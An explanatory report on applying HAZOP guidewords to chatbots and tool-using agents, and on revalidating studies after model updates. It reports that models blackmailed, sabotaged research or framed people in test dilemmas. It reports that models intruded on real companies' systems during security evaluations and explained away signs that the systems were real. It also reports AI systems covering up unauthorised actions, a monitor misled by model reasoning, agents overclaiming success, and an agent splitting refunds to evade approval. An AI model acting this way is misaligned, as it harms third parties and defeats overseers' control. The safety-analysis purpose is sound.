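### How OpenAI analysed Codex

One of the earliest published hazard analyses of a language model didn't use guidewords. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI assessed Codex, a model it had fine-tuned on public code to write programs from English descriptions.

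The team measured what Codex could do before looking for hazards, because a traditional analysis implicitly relies on knowing a system's capacities, limits and ways of failing. An engineer who applies the guideword NO to a pump already knows what pumps do, but nobody had that knowledge of Codex. The team found that Codex coped with two or three interdependent variables, struggled with four or more, and failed at programs whose parts run at the same time and must stay synchronized. A single word in the request often determined whether the code was correct.

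Khlaaf and colleagues then searched for hazards by source, to make sure that they covered a wide range. They used six groups of sources: applications, alignment (whether the model's behaviour matches the user's intentions), system design, law and regulation, defence and security, and economic and environmental effects. For each hazard they combined a severity from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor) with a probability from A (frequent) to E (improbable). Three of their examples show how this worked:

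| Hazard | Initial rating | Rating with controls |
|---|---|---|
| Someone uses Codex to help build an aerospace or weapons system | 1E | 3E |
| Codex writes code that encodes bias against some groups | 2B | 2C |
| Codex continues a program that has bugs by adding more bugs | 2B | 2C |

The first row has a probability rating of E because the capability tests showed that Codex could handle only narrow, tightly specified tasks. Khlaaf and colleagues expected this risk to grow as models improved. On their scale, a 2B risk is unacceptable and means stopping operations, while a 2C risk goes to senior management for a decision. The controls on the weapons hazard did not change the required response in this way, since 1E and 3E are both acceptable after a management review. Those controls, which include limits on how much people can use the model, lower the severity rating but not the probability,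 although one would expect them to lower the probability instead.

A guideword study could easily have missed the weapons hazard, because Codex would be writing exactly the code the person asked for. The bugs are more like flattery, because when a programmer makes a subtle mistake, the model continues in the same style instead of correcting it.

Khlaaf and colleagues also changed the usual severity categories, because they considered the standard definitions insufficient for the new kinds of harm that language models can cause. They added incitement, manipulation, radicalisation, discrimination and "consequential error", where a model's output leads people to misjudge something that affects their lives. The false reassurance about the swollen battery would count as a consequential error, but a wrong answer about whom a celebrity is dating would not.

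Starting from losses can reveal failures that guidewords don't readily suggest. One of the paper's examples is a model that affirms a user's violent behaviour in a therapy setting. A team that starts with "the customer is hurt because the assistant agreed with them" has identified flattery without needing a parameter called agreement, though the team still has to think of that loss.

### One model, many uses

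In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) criticises the hazard sources in the Codex study as too general to help find hazards systematically. The larger problem, in Khlaaf's view, is that a general model has too many applications for anyone to assess its safety as a whole, so developers should assess the risks of each intended use separately. Khlaaf compares this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design under particular requirements and have no procedure for a "generic" vehicle.

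The argument fits HAZOP well. Guiochet warns that the method's results are questionable when the boundary of a study is too vast or poorly defined, and a boundary that includes everything people might type into a chatbot is extremely vast.

Khlaaf borrows the operational design domain from automated driving to define a use. The description covers the field of application, the people involved, the part of the system where a hazard arises (such as the training data or the interface), protected characteristics such as age and disability, and the assets at stake. Assessors go through these lists and consider how the entries interact. In one example, an image classifier for skin cancer misses a cancer on a skin tone that its training data underrepresents.

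This makes the problem smaller, but not small. With the field of application fixed, Khlaaf's lists still have 8 main kinds of people, 6 parts of the system, 19 characteristics and 7 assets. Choosing one from each gives

$$8 \times 6 \times 19 \times 7 = 6{,}384$$

combinations. A team would have to skip most of them, as HAZOP teams do with pairings such as "no temperature".

Customers won't keep to the defined use either. Someone will ask the shop's assistant how to treat a burn from the battery, or whether to sue. With a defined use, the team can at least apply OTHER THAN to the customer's question, treat it as a deviation, and decide how the assistant should respond. For the burn, the intended reply might direct the customer to emergency care. The worksheet for a general-purpose chatbot has no equivalent row, because a question about burns is as much a part of its use as any other.

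A developer that sells a model to thousands of shops can't study each shop's returns policy, and a shop knows little about where the model tends to fail. They could reasonably divide the analysis, with the developer publishing capability tests like those for Codex and each shop describing how it uses the model.

### Published behaviour specifications

Some developers publish documents that closely resemble a design intent. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave, and Anthropic's constitution describes how its model Claude should act and why. These documents could supply the missing reference for a general-purpose model and fill gaps in a shop's own instructions.

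Documents such as OpenAI's Model Spec can help a team identify parameters. The Model Spec includes an instruction not to flatter users, so a team that worked through it would come across flattery, the problem that the support worksheet missed. It also ranks OpenAI's instructions above those of the business using the model, and the business's above the user's. A team could apply REVERSE to that order and ask what happens if a customer's message overrides the shop's rules.

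Some guidewords have distinct meanings when applied to broad qualities. LESS + helpfulness means a needless refusal, and MORE + helpfulness means assistance with something dangerous. Other combinations, such as EARLY + honesty, have no obvious meaning.

Agreement between reviewers is the weak point, because such documents leave many cases to judgement. Anthropic's training work provides some evidence of this. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used a language model to select examples of good behaviour for training, and got worse results when they used their usual scoring model instead. They believe the scoring model was poorly calibrated about appropriate behaviour in those situations. If automated judges from one company can differ in this way, two human reviewers with the same document probably will too.

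Khlaaf's more basic objection is that AI developers have treated a model that matches human intentions as safe, although a system can do what it was meant to do and still hurt people. Suppose the shop instructs its assistant to talk customers out of returning things. If the assistant does this politely and truthfully, the team has no deviation to record, even if some customers keep a faulty heater as a result. A team needs to check the intended behaviour first, as SHARD requires for data flows, even when it has a published specification.

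### How far training instils a specification

Kutasov and colleagues measured how far an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, behaved as its developers intended. They put it in fictional dilemmas where it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Anthropic's constitution doesn't directly mention these situations, so good behaviour depends on the model applying its general principles. They then gave copies of the model different extra training:

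| Extra training | Size (tokens) | Misbehaviour in the dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples, with better ethical reasoning in the replies | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Examples of an AI advising users about the users' own dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

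The last two rows have about the same score, but the model trained on advice did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. Training on cases that resemble a test can raise the test score without improving much else. This should worry a HAZOP team, because the natural entry in the action column is "add examples of this deviation and retrain". If the shop did that for swollen vacuum-cleaner batteries, that row of the HAZOP worksheet would look closed, but the assistant might still omit the warning about an overheating hairdryer.

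The advice examples also give some support to using a constitution as a reference. Kutasov and colleagues split the document into sections, generated a dilemma for each, and had Claude rewrite its draft reply using the relevant section. Without the rewriting, misbehaviour stayed at 19%. The text was therefore specific enough for a model to improve replies by checking them against it, which is roughly what a reviewer does when looking for deviations. Two people with the same section might still mark different replies.

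In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Models that could recall the constitution better also tended to behave better, so they hadn't merely memorised it. But they gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. In a test of research sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Shops often give their assistants their own names, so a team might reasonably apply the guideword OTHER THAN to the name and rerun its tests. Newer models may not have this weakness.

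Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Lindsey adds that newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. A team that fills in the cause column from a model's written reasoning may therefore learn less than before.

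Results are better for failures that people can already measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents invent training methods against ten such failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark held out from training, in multi-turn audits, and on larger models. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. However, all ten failures already had names and public benchmarks, whereas a HAZOP study is meant to find failures that have not been named or benchmarked.

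### What other hazard studies of language models examine

Most published studies that combine language models with hazard analysis use the model as the analyst, which is easy to miss from their titles. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) asked ChatGPT and Gemini to carry out STPA and the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), a method for studying how ordinary variations in people's work can combine into an accident. Neither model analysed the system as a whole or built on its own earlier answers. The study tested older models as safety analysts and didn't identify the hazards of a chatbot.

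A few studies analyse the language model itself. Zafar, Carella and Mata (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Large Language Models on Safety-Critical Processes*, applied STPA to models that engineers use in safety work. They found risks in how the tool behaves and in how people interact with it, and recommended validating the output and training the engineers. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to a similar tool and found hazards mostly in the software around the model, such as failing to log a request to the model or emailing a report that still has unresolved errors.

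*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) comes closest to using guidewords. Its checklist covers whether a control action could be absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of sequence, prolonged or stopped early. The action it analyses is a data scientist changing a language model. This action passes the three tests more easily than a paragraph of text does, because people can usually agree on whether and when someone made a change.

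For the shop, this kind of study would find hazards that the worksheet can't. Suppose someone corrects the help page on batteries, but the assistant keeps using a saved copy of the old one. Its replies would match that copy, so a reviewer with the same copy would see no deviation. A diagram of who updates the pages and how the changes reach the assistant would make the gap much easier to see, though it wouldn't help anyone notice that the assistant had invented a courier service.

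Searches of the web and the research literature found no HAZOP study of a chatbot. Lee and colleagues had language models write HAZOP worksheets for a chemical plant, and Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *AI-assisted HAZOP*, tried something similar for a water production system. Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, include HAZOP in a catalogue of more than 100 ways to manage the risks of products built on language models, but don't work through an example. They cite a trial of the catalogue on a product that, much like the support assistant, answered questions from a store of documents. About 15% of the strategies looked highly promising for reducing false answers and were new to the project.

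No direct evidence yet shows that guidewords find more chatbot failures than an ordinary discussion would. A shop could test this fairly cheaply. Before it launches its assistant, two groups would spend the same amount of time listing possible failures, one with guidewords and one without. After six months, the shop would compare both lists with its customers' complaints.

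## Applying guidewords to agents that act through tools

A language model uses a tool by making a tool call, a short structured message containing the tool's name and its arguments, which are the details the tool needs. A call such as "refund, order 4417, $180" has a definite time and effect, so anyone can compare it with what should have happened. The payment record shows who received how much, and when. This makes a refund easier to judge than the length or tone of a chatbot's reply, about which reviewers might disagree.

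Suppose the online shop turns its support assistant into an agent that can look up an order, read the returns policy, ask staff for approval, issue a refund and email the customer. Refunds above $100 need approval. The customer with the swollen battery paid $180 for the vacuum cleaner and wants a refund.

### The refund tool as a node

Take one call to the refund tool as the node. The intent is to pay back what the customer is owed, once, to the person who placed the order, after any approval that the shop requires. An illustrative worksheet might look like this:

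| Guideword | Deviation | Cause | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| NO | No refund, though the assistant has told the customer it is on its way | Refund tool returned an error and the assistant ignored it | Send the confirmation from the payment system, not the assistant |
| MORE (number) | Refund issued twice | Connection failed after the money had gone, so the assistant tried again | Give each refund a reference number and reject repeats |
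| MORE, LESS (amount) | Wrong amount | Assistant used today's price instead of the price paid | Reject anything above the price paid; show staff both figures |
| OTHER THAN | Money goes to the wrong customer | Two customers have the same name | Accept only orders from the account that is logged in |
| BEFORE | Refund issued before approval | Customer wrote that a manager had already agreed | Make the tool check the staff system for an approval |

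These rows do well on the three tests from the chatbot worksheet. The parameters have intended values, the deviations need different fixes, and two reviewers with the payment records would nearly always agree. A program could do most of the reviewing. The causes are also more useful than "incorrect interpretation of camera data", since an engineer can deliberately cut the connection and observe what the assistant does.

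Most of the actions take a decision away from the model. If the refund tool checks for approval itself, the shop doesn't have to rely on the assistant to ask. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent can lose an instruction to ask first. When a long task fills the model's context window, the surrounding software summarises the earlier part, and the summary may leave out "confirm before acting". This has already led agents to take destructive actions in real use, with no attacker involved.

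### Operating procedures as a precedent

HAZOP teams have long studied human actions in a similar way. In a procedural HAZOP, each node is a step in a written procedure. *An Illustration of HAZOP Study for a Procedure*, an appendix to a HAZOP handbook, uses the example of replacing a section of hydrocarbon pipeline, which is loosely modelled on a 1971 article in an ICI safety newsletter. The guidewords need little change. The University of Idaho's interpretations of the guidewords for the order of steps include a skipped step, missing actions and extra actions.

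Such studies seem to be worth the trouble. *Efficient PHA of Non Continuous Operating Modes*, published by the Process Improvement Institute, estimates that hazard studies miss perhaps 60% to 80% of the accident scenarios in non-routine operations, because most teams concentrate on normal running. (The firm sells the remedy.)

The work can be tedious, though. According to Safety Solutions' *How to Run an Efficient Procedural HAZOP Without Missing Real Risks*, a team applies eight to ten guidewords to each step, and a procedure can have dozens of steps. A five-step refund with nine guidewords gives 45 rows, which would take less than a day at the pace the consultancy quotes for ordinary studies. The consultancy also advises teams on what to skip, but only some of that advice suits agents.

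One of its rules is to assume that the error happens and go straight to the consequences. This works well for an agent, because reviewers could otherwise debate at length whether a model would issue a refund early.

Another rule is to consider only substitute actions that someone could reasonably confuse with the right one. If the procedure calls for starting the standby pump, the team considers an operator starting the duty pump, but not one isolating a filter. The rule relies on knowing what mistakes people make. No clerk would mark the cleaner as lost in the post by accident, but an agent that can't get approval might do so because lost parcels don't need approval.

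Safety Solutions also sees little value in applying guidewords to steps that are themselves checks. But an agent's checks should stay in the study, because the agent may report a check that it never made.

### Steps that don't exist yet

A plant's written procedure exists before the HAZOP team meets. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic system as one that receives a goal, breaks it into sub-tasks by itself, acts, looks at the results and revises its plan, while people check on it far less often than it acts. Such an agent writes its procedure as it goes, so the team can examine its tools in advance but not its steps.

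With *T* tools and *n* steps, the number of possible sequences is *T*ⁿ. For 10 tools and 20 steps, that is

$$10^{20}$$

before anyone counts the different arguments each call could have. Reading one sequence a second would take about three trillion years.

Nobody has to read them all, for the same reason that nobody has to list every image a pedestrian detector might see. The row for BEFORE covers every sequence in which a refund comes before any approval. If the agent picked tools at random, neither tool would appear in 0.8²⁰, or about 1%, of sequences. In the rest, the refund and the approval would be equally likely to come first, so the share with an unapproved refund is

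$$\frac{1 - 0.8^{20}}{2} \approx 49\%$$

One check inside the refund tool rules out nearly half of the sequences. Real agents don't pick tools at random, but the check works regardless of how they pick them.

The harder cases are sequences in which each call is acceptable on its own. Suppose staff are slow to approve the $180 refund, so the agent issues two refunds of $90. The shop allows partial refunds, each is below $100, and the total doesn't exceed the price paid. The customer gets the right amount, but the agent has bypassed the approval rule, and it could do the same for a refund that staff would have refused.

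The team could look for such cases by reviewing every ordered pair of tools, which gives only 100 rows for 10 tools. The pair "refund, then refund" would probably lead someone to think of splitting a large refund into smaller ones, and the shop could then apply the $100 limit to the total for each order. Ordered triples would give 1,000 rows, which would take many meetings to review, and some harms will arise only from longer sequences of calls.

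Designers can also restrict the agent. If the software allows only two tools at each step, the number of sequences falls to 2²⁰, or about a million. If it fixes the order, only one sequence is left and a procedural HAZOP works much as it would in a plant. But the shop would then lose the flexibility that made it want an agent.

Agents now do much longer tasks than refunds. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report measurements by the evaluator METR, mostly on software tasks. METR estimates how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. This was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, it had reached up to 27 hours for public models on newer, harder tasks with checkable answers, and METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

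If a person takes one action a minute, 27 hours is 1,620 steps. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others. It would get through a five-step refund without a mistake 99.5% of the time, but through the long task only

$$0.999^{1620} \approx 20\%$$

of the time. Agents catch and correct some of their own mistakes, so real results needn't be this bad. Still, a worksheet that treats each step separately would have the same rows for both tasks.

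### When the user's instruction creates the function

Chen and colleagues, who built the ARGOS system for household robots, raise the more basic objection that traditional hazard analysis starts from a fixed list of functions, such as "navigate" and "lift", and looks for the risks of each. A robot that takes instructions in ordinary language has no such list, because a user can create a function that the manufacturer never listed, such as "carry hot soup past a playing child", by asking for it. They add that most tools that use language models to automate hazard analysis also start from such a list.

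This is a good objection to listing tasks, but it is weaker against listing the means of carrying them out. The robot still has one set of wheels and one gripper, whatever it is carrying. Chen and colleagues rely on this themselves, because their system writes its safety requirements from a fixed list of the robot's capabilities, including how hard it can brake. In the shop, a customer might ask for help with a duplicate wedding present bought by a relative who has since closed the account. No one planned for that request, but any refund still has to go through the refund tool.

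Applying guidewords to each of an agent's tools works better when the tools are narrow, such as one that only refunds an order. A tool that runs any program the agent writes also takes up one row on the list of tools, but it can do almost anything a computer can, so applying NO or MORE to it achieves very little. A shop that wants a useful HAZOP study should probably replace such a tool with several narrow ones.

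### Which agent failures fit a guideword

*Agent DoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, lists agent failures that can be compared with guidewords. It classifies each risk by where it comes from, how the agent fails and what harm results. These categories closely match the cause, deviation and consequence columns of a HAZOP worksheet. There are 8 sources, 11 failure modes and 10 kinds of harm, which makes 880 combinations.

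The columns are as hard to keep separate here as in a chemical plant. The paper criticises earlier lists for mixing sources with results, but it describes unauthorised access as a harm in one place and as agent behaviour in another. Its list of sources also has a familiar gap. Seven of the eight are fairly specific, such as outdated information or a corrupted reply from a tool, but the eighth covers every mistake that starts inside the model.

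The 11 failure modes can be matched to guidewords roughly as follows:

| Failure mode | Closest guideword | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Unconfirmed or over-privileged action | BEFORE (approval), MORE (permission) | Good |
| Procedural deviation or inaction | NO, PART OF, BEFORE, AFTER | Good |
| Inefficient or wasteful execution | MORE (calls, time or cost) | Good |
| Unauthorised disclosure of information | AS WELL AS (data), OTHER THAN (recipient) | Good |
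| Improper tool use | MORE, LESS, OTHER THAN (arguments) | Partial: misses a correct call in the wrong situation |
| Insecure interaction or execution | OTHER THAN (source) | Partial: needs a list of trusted sources |
| Inaccurate or misleading information | OTHER THAN, AS WELL AS | Partial: needs something to check against |
| Flawed planning or reasoning | OTHER THAN | Poor: would cover any bad plan |
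| Harmful or offensive content | AS WELL AS | Poor: no parameter with an intended value |
| Instructions for harmful activity | None | Poor: may be exactly what the user asked for |
| Malicious programs | None | Poor: same problem |

The four good matches concern permissions, the order of steps, budgets and access to data, all of which someone at the shop can write down in advance. Flawed planning is the worst gap, because an agent's plan determines which calls it makes. A row that reads "OTHER THAN the right plan" wouldn't help with any failure, because it would describe nearly all of them.

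### How often agents fail

In the ToolEmu benchmark, even the safest agent tested failed in its use of tools 23.9% of the time, though this figure comes from research published in 2024 and is now out of date. Li and colleagues, who cite the figure in their survey of 40 agent-safety benchmarks, list wrong arguments, such as the wrong recipient or account, as the most common failure when agents carry out an otherwise reasonable plan. This supports spending time on the rows for amount and customer.

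More recent results come from Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*. They took 618 everyday tasks, such as changing the password of a payment app, and built up to six versions of each. One version had no hazards, one had all of them, and the others had one each:

- Someone other than the user asks for a change to the task.
- Text in a record that the agent reads asks for an unrelated action.
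- The agent comes across a reason to change something in an app that the task doesn't involve.
- A change fails with an error that doesn't show whether it took effect.

The last of these caused the double refund in the worksheet. The agent should check what happened before it tries again. This hazard was the most damaging for weaker models, which failed 34% of the tasks they had previously passed. For stronger models, requests from other people did the most damage.

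Across 16 models, the average pass rate fell from 69.5% with no hazards to 31.3% with all four. Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 96.6% to 56.0%. Lia and Dipta point out that the strongest models fell furthest, but those models also started higher. Relative to its starting pass rate, Fable 5.1 fell by 42%, compared with 55% for the average. Agents also claimed more success than they had achieved in 61.4% of runs with all the hazards, up from 27.4%. This is a good reason for the shop to send its refund confirmations from the payment system.

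Lia and Dipta planted the hazards on purpose, so these figures don't predict the shop's failure rate. The setup is more useful as a way to test a worksheet. Four hazards have 16 possible combinations, but six versions are enough to show what each hazard does alone and whether all four together cause a failure that none causes alone. Six versions can't show which two or three hazards combined to cause that failure.

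The shop also can't just buy the safest model, because safety benchmarks rank models differently. Li and colleagues ran 12 models on four safety benchmarks and found that agreement between the rankings was 0.10, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. Some disagreement is reasonable, because the benchmarks test different things, from harmful requests to bending the rules to reach a goal. None of the four was chosen to test mistakes in using tools, which the shop most needs to know about.

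### Connected when it should be isolated

In 2026, Anthropic found four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. In each test, the model had to retrieve secret text from a made-up company's network. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the test machines were connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding with the partner that built the tests, and neither side had noticed.

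A HAZOP team could have studied the test set-up before any model ran. These illustrative rows cover what went wrong:

| Node | Guideword | Deviation | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link to the internet | REVERSE | Connected when it should be isolated | Try to reach an outside address before each run; stop if it works |
| Instructions to the model | PART OF | No statement of which systems are in scope | List them |
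| Simulated target | NO | Model can't reach it and looks elsewhere | Check that the exercise can be completed |
| Name of the target | OTHER THAN | A real company has the same name | Search for the name first |

The first row could have been written without hindsight, even though hindsight makes good rows easy to write. The stated intent was isolation, and REVERSE gives its opposite directly. Anthropic also believes checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped.

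It is less certain that the team would have acted on the row, because everyone involved believed that the machines were isolated. A team working from the documents might have written "no internet access" in the safeguard column without checking it, or left the link off the diagram, so there would have been no node to study. The row helps only if it leads someone to test the connection. People from both organisations should take part in the study.

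Two other incidents from the same summer show how much the analysis depends on the design intent. OpenAI's models also reached the internet from a test environment that should have been isolated, but they did so by finding an unknown flaw in the software. The same row covers this, with the agent itself as the cause, but a connection test before the run would have found nothing wrong. In an incident at the UK AI Security Institute, the testers had deliberately given a Claude model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Because the connection was part of the design intent, only a row for the set-up working as planned could have covered the danger.

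The study would have revealed much less about how the models behaved once they were connected. Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, but changed its mind in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The models had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real and had pursued the task recklessly. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When researchers reran Claude Mythos 5 from points in its incident with clearer signs that it was on the real internet, its actions changed little until the evidence was unambiguous.

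Anthropic's own tests before release hadn't anticipated this either. They had never combined mixed signals about whether the setting was real with a task that had no solution inside its permitted scope. It later built a simulated version, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs and two newer models did so in about a third. (An automated tester was actively trying to provoke such actions, so ordinary use should produce fewer.)

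One safeguard also depended on the model it was guarding against. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning along with its actions. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. A HAZOP team would recognise this problem from the furnace alarm that fails along with its controller, but only if someone asked what information the monitor uses.

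### Guidewords for the designed parts, other methods for the choices

A team can apply guidewords to the parts of an agent that people design, mainly its tools, permissions and approvals. Approvals should be a separate node. If staff approve an agent's refunds, for example, PART OF could mean that they see only the agent's summary of a case and not the customer's messages. OTHER THAN could mean that the agent uses an approval for one order to refund another. MORE could mean that staff get so many requests that they start clicking "yes" without reading them, which Syed and colleagues call approval fatigue.

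The shop needs other methods to assess the agent's choices. It can run the agent many times in a copy of its systems, with and without planted hazards, and count the failures. It can also have a separate monitor check each step as the agent works. *Agent DoG* points out that checking only the final message isn't enough, because a polite and accurate reply can follow a harmful action.

The test results should influence how much the agent can do. If the assistant splits refunds in 1 of 200 trial runs, the shop might lower its limits or disable partial refunds until the engineers have fixed the problem. Some limits are worth having even if every trial goes well. If the payment system stops issuing unapproved refunds once they reach $2,000 in a day, the shop can't lose more than that through them each day, whatever steps the agent takes.

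## Keeping the study valid when the model is retrained or updated

A HAZOP worksheet describes a system as it was when the team studied it. Engineers can keep a chemical plant's worksheet up to date because the plant changes slowly and visibly enough, but the language model behind a shop's website can change overnight without anyone at the shop knowing.

### How plants keep a study current

The US federal rule *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (29 CFR 1910.119, eCFR text current to August 2026) applies to plants that handle large amounts of dangerous chemicals and lists HAZOP among the accepted methods of hazard analysis. At least every five years, a team must update and revalidate the analysis so that it matches the current process. Between those reviews, the plant must have a written procedure for managing changes to chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures.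 Before making a change, the plant must consider its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, any new operating instructions, how long it will last, and who must authorise it.

Guidance attached to the rule counts revisions to computer programs as changes and warns that temporary changes have caused a number of catastrophes. A checklist may be enough for a minor change, but a complex change may need a hazard evaluation.

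Teams usually restudy only the modified nodes, though the rule doesn't explicitly allow this. If the plant in Kletz's study installed a more powerful transfer pump, the team would go back to MORE flow and MORE pressure on that line and check whether the settling tank's overflow was still big enough. It could skip the rows for parts of the plant that the change can't affect.

The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", which it defines as one that "satisfies the design specification". A plant can therefore swap a worn pump for a new one of the same model without a review.

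### Why nobody can locate a retraining on the diagram

Suppose SMIRK's developers add 200 images of people in wheelchairs and retrain the network. The diagram stays the same, with a camera image going in and a report coming out. But training makes the parts of a network depend on one another, so its output for any other image may change too.

The effects of updating a language model aren't confined to the subject of the new training examples. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) gave small open models as little as one step of extra training on a single ordinary conversation. They then sent each model the letter "x", which had nothing to do with the conversation, and recorded the probabilities it gave to the most likely next tokens. A statistical test could detect that these probabilities had shifted, although shifts this small would rarely change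 a reply.

The exemption for replacements in kind fails for the same reason. A retrained network with the same inputs, outputs and accuracy target meets the whole specification, so on a literal reading it could skip the review. D'Amour and colleagues' copies of ResNet-50 often disagreed despite nearly equal scores, and *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) examines how such disagreement affects an update. Two copies of a larger network, ResNet-152, were both 78.3% accurate but differed on 10.4% of the test images. If each copy is right in half of those cases, replacing one with the other changes 5.2% of the answers from right to wrong.

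### Counting the new mistakes

A negative flip is a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Yan and colleagues define the negative flip rate as the share of all test cases that are negative flips.

Suppose a detector's errors on 10,000 cases fall from 500 to 400 after retraining:

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 9,350 | 150 | 9,500 |
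| Old model wrong | 250 | 250 | 500 |
| Total | 9,600 | 400 | 10,000 |

$$\text{negative flip rate} = \frac{150}{10{,}000} = 1.5\%$$

The error rate has dropped from 5% to 4%, but more than a third of the remaining errors are new. The two totals can't reveal this. With 500 errors before and 400 after, the number of new errors could be anything from 0 to 400, so engineers have to compare the models case by case. (Some researchers divide by the cases that the old model got right, which here gives 150 out of 9,500, or about 1.6%.)

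The HAZOP team chose the safeguards with the old model's errors in mind, so they may not cover new ones. If the old network missed people in dark coats at dusk, the developers may have fitted a light sensor and a lock-out. If the new network finds those people but misses people pushing prams at noon, the lock-out won't protect the people it misses.

Developers can train a new model to produce fewer negative flips. Yan and colleagues added a term to the loss that penalises the new network for moving away from the old one's outputs, with extra weight on training images that the old one got right. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, this cut the negative flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35% and left the overall error rate almost unchanged. More than a third of the flips remained, however, and only someone who controls the training can use the method.

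It is also hard to predict which cases will flip. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared several warning signs across six updates of open language models. The new model's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions, while measures of how much the two versions disagreed helped more often on code. They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. This produced a clear net gain in only one of the three cases they describe, because the old model got some questions wrong that the new one had right.

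### Five changes and the rows they reopen

| Change | What to reopen | What can usually stand |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Causes, safeguards and error rates in every row for the model's output; rows elsewhere that count the model as a safeguard | Deviations and their consequences, if the rest of the system is the same |
| Supplier's silent update | The same, as soon as somebody notices | The same |
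| New prompt | Every row for the model's replies and choices | Limits that other software enforces |
| New tool | New rows for the tool and its pairings with other tools; rows for the agent's choices | Limits inside the existing tools |
| Changed world, unchanged model | Rows whose conditions, error rates or right answers have changed | Rows for conditions that are the same as before |

Much of the worksheet remains valid after retraining, because a study that treats the model as a black box, like Molloy and McDermid's, applies to any network with the same outputs. The team still has to find out when the new network fails.

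Adding a tool is the change most like an ordinary plant modification, because the tool has a place on the diagram. Adding an eleventh tool to an agent with ten creates 21 new ordered pairs to review. It may also change how the agent uses the old tools, for example if using a "goodwill voucher" tool is easier than asking for approval of a refund.

A prompt is also easy to find, but it affects every reply. In April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to make its coding assistant, Claude Code, less wordy. Combined with other prompt changes, the instruction made the assistant's code worse, and the company removed it four days later. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the instruction was one of three product changes behind the complaints, and that the model's weights hadn't changed. The shop could easily make a similar mistake by asking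 for shorter replies because the assistant buries safety warnings in a page of text. The assistant might then leave out the warnings.

Restoring old instructions can also do harm. In July 2025, an update to xAI's chatbot Grok brought back a set of outdated ones, and the chatbot posted antisemitic remarks. The update was live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

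When the world changes, nobody has to propose or approve a change to the model, so the procedure for managing change never starts. Suppose the shop begins to sell electric bicycles, whose batteries need different handling. The assistant may give the same battery advice as before, which is now wrong for some customers. Someone on the team that chooses products would have to know that a new kind of battery means the study's rows on battery advice need another review.

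### Updates that nobody announces

A supplier's silent update is the worst case for a worksheet because the team doesn't know there is anything to review. Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 hosted models for more than four months and flagged a change when a model's output probabilities moved far more than usual. They found 37 suspected changes across seven providers. That is about 0.86 per model per year, or four in the five years that a US plant may wait between revalidations. Some may have been changes to hardware or software rather than to the model. The rate varied a lot, and they detected none on OpenAI's 19 models.

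*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines what nine model providers disclose. Seven publish numerical safety results, but none gives outsiders a way to verify that the model answering a request is the one in the safety report. A model's name is a poor guide to which version is running, since DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months.

The evidence for silent changes needs careful reading, though. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) cite a study in which the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% within three months. They say this happened without a version change, but Chauvin and colleagues point out that the study explicitly compared different versions. Chishti and colleagues also saw a database function pass all their tests one day and fail one the next, and they attribute this to a silent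 change. They ran each prompt only a few times, so ordinary randomness could explain the difference.

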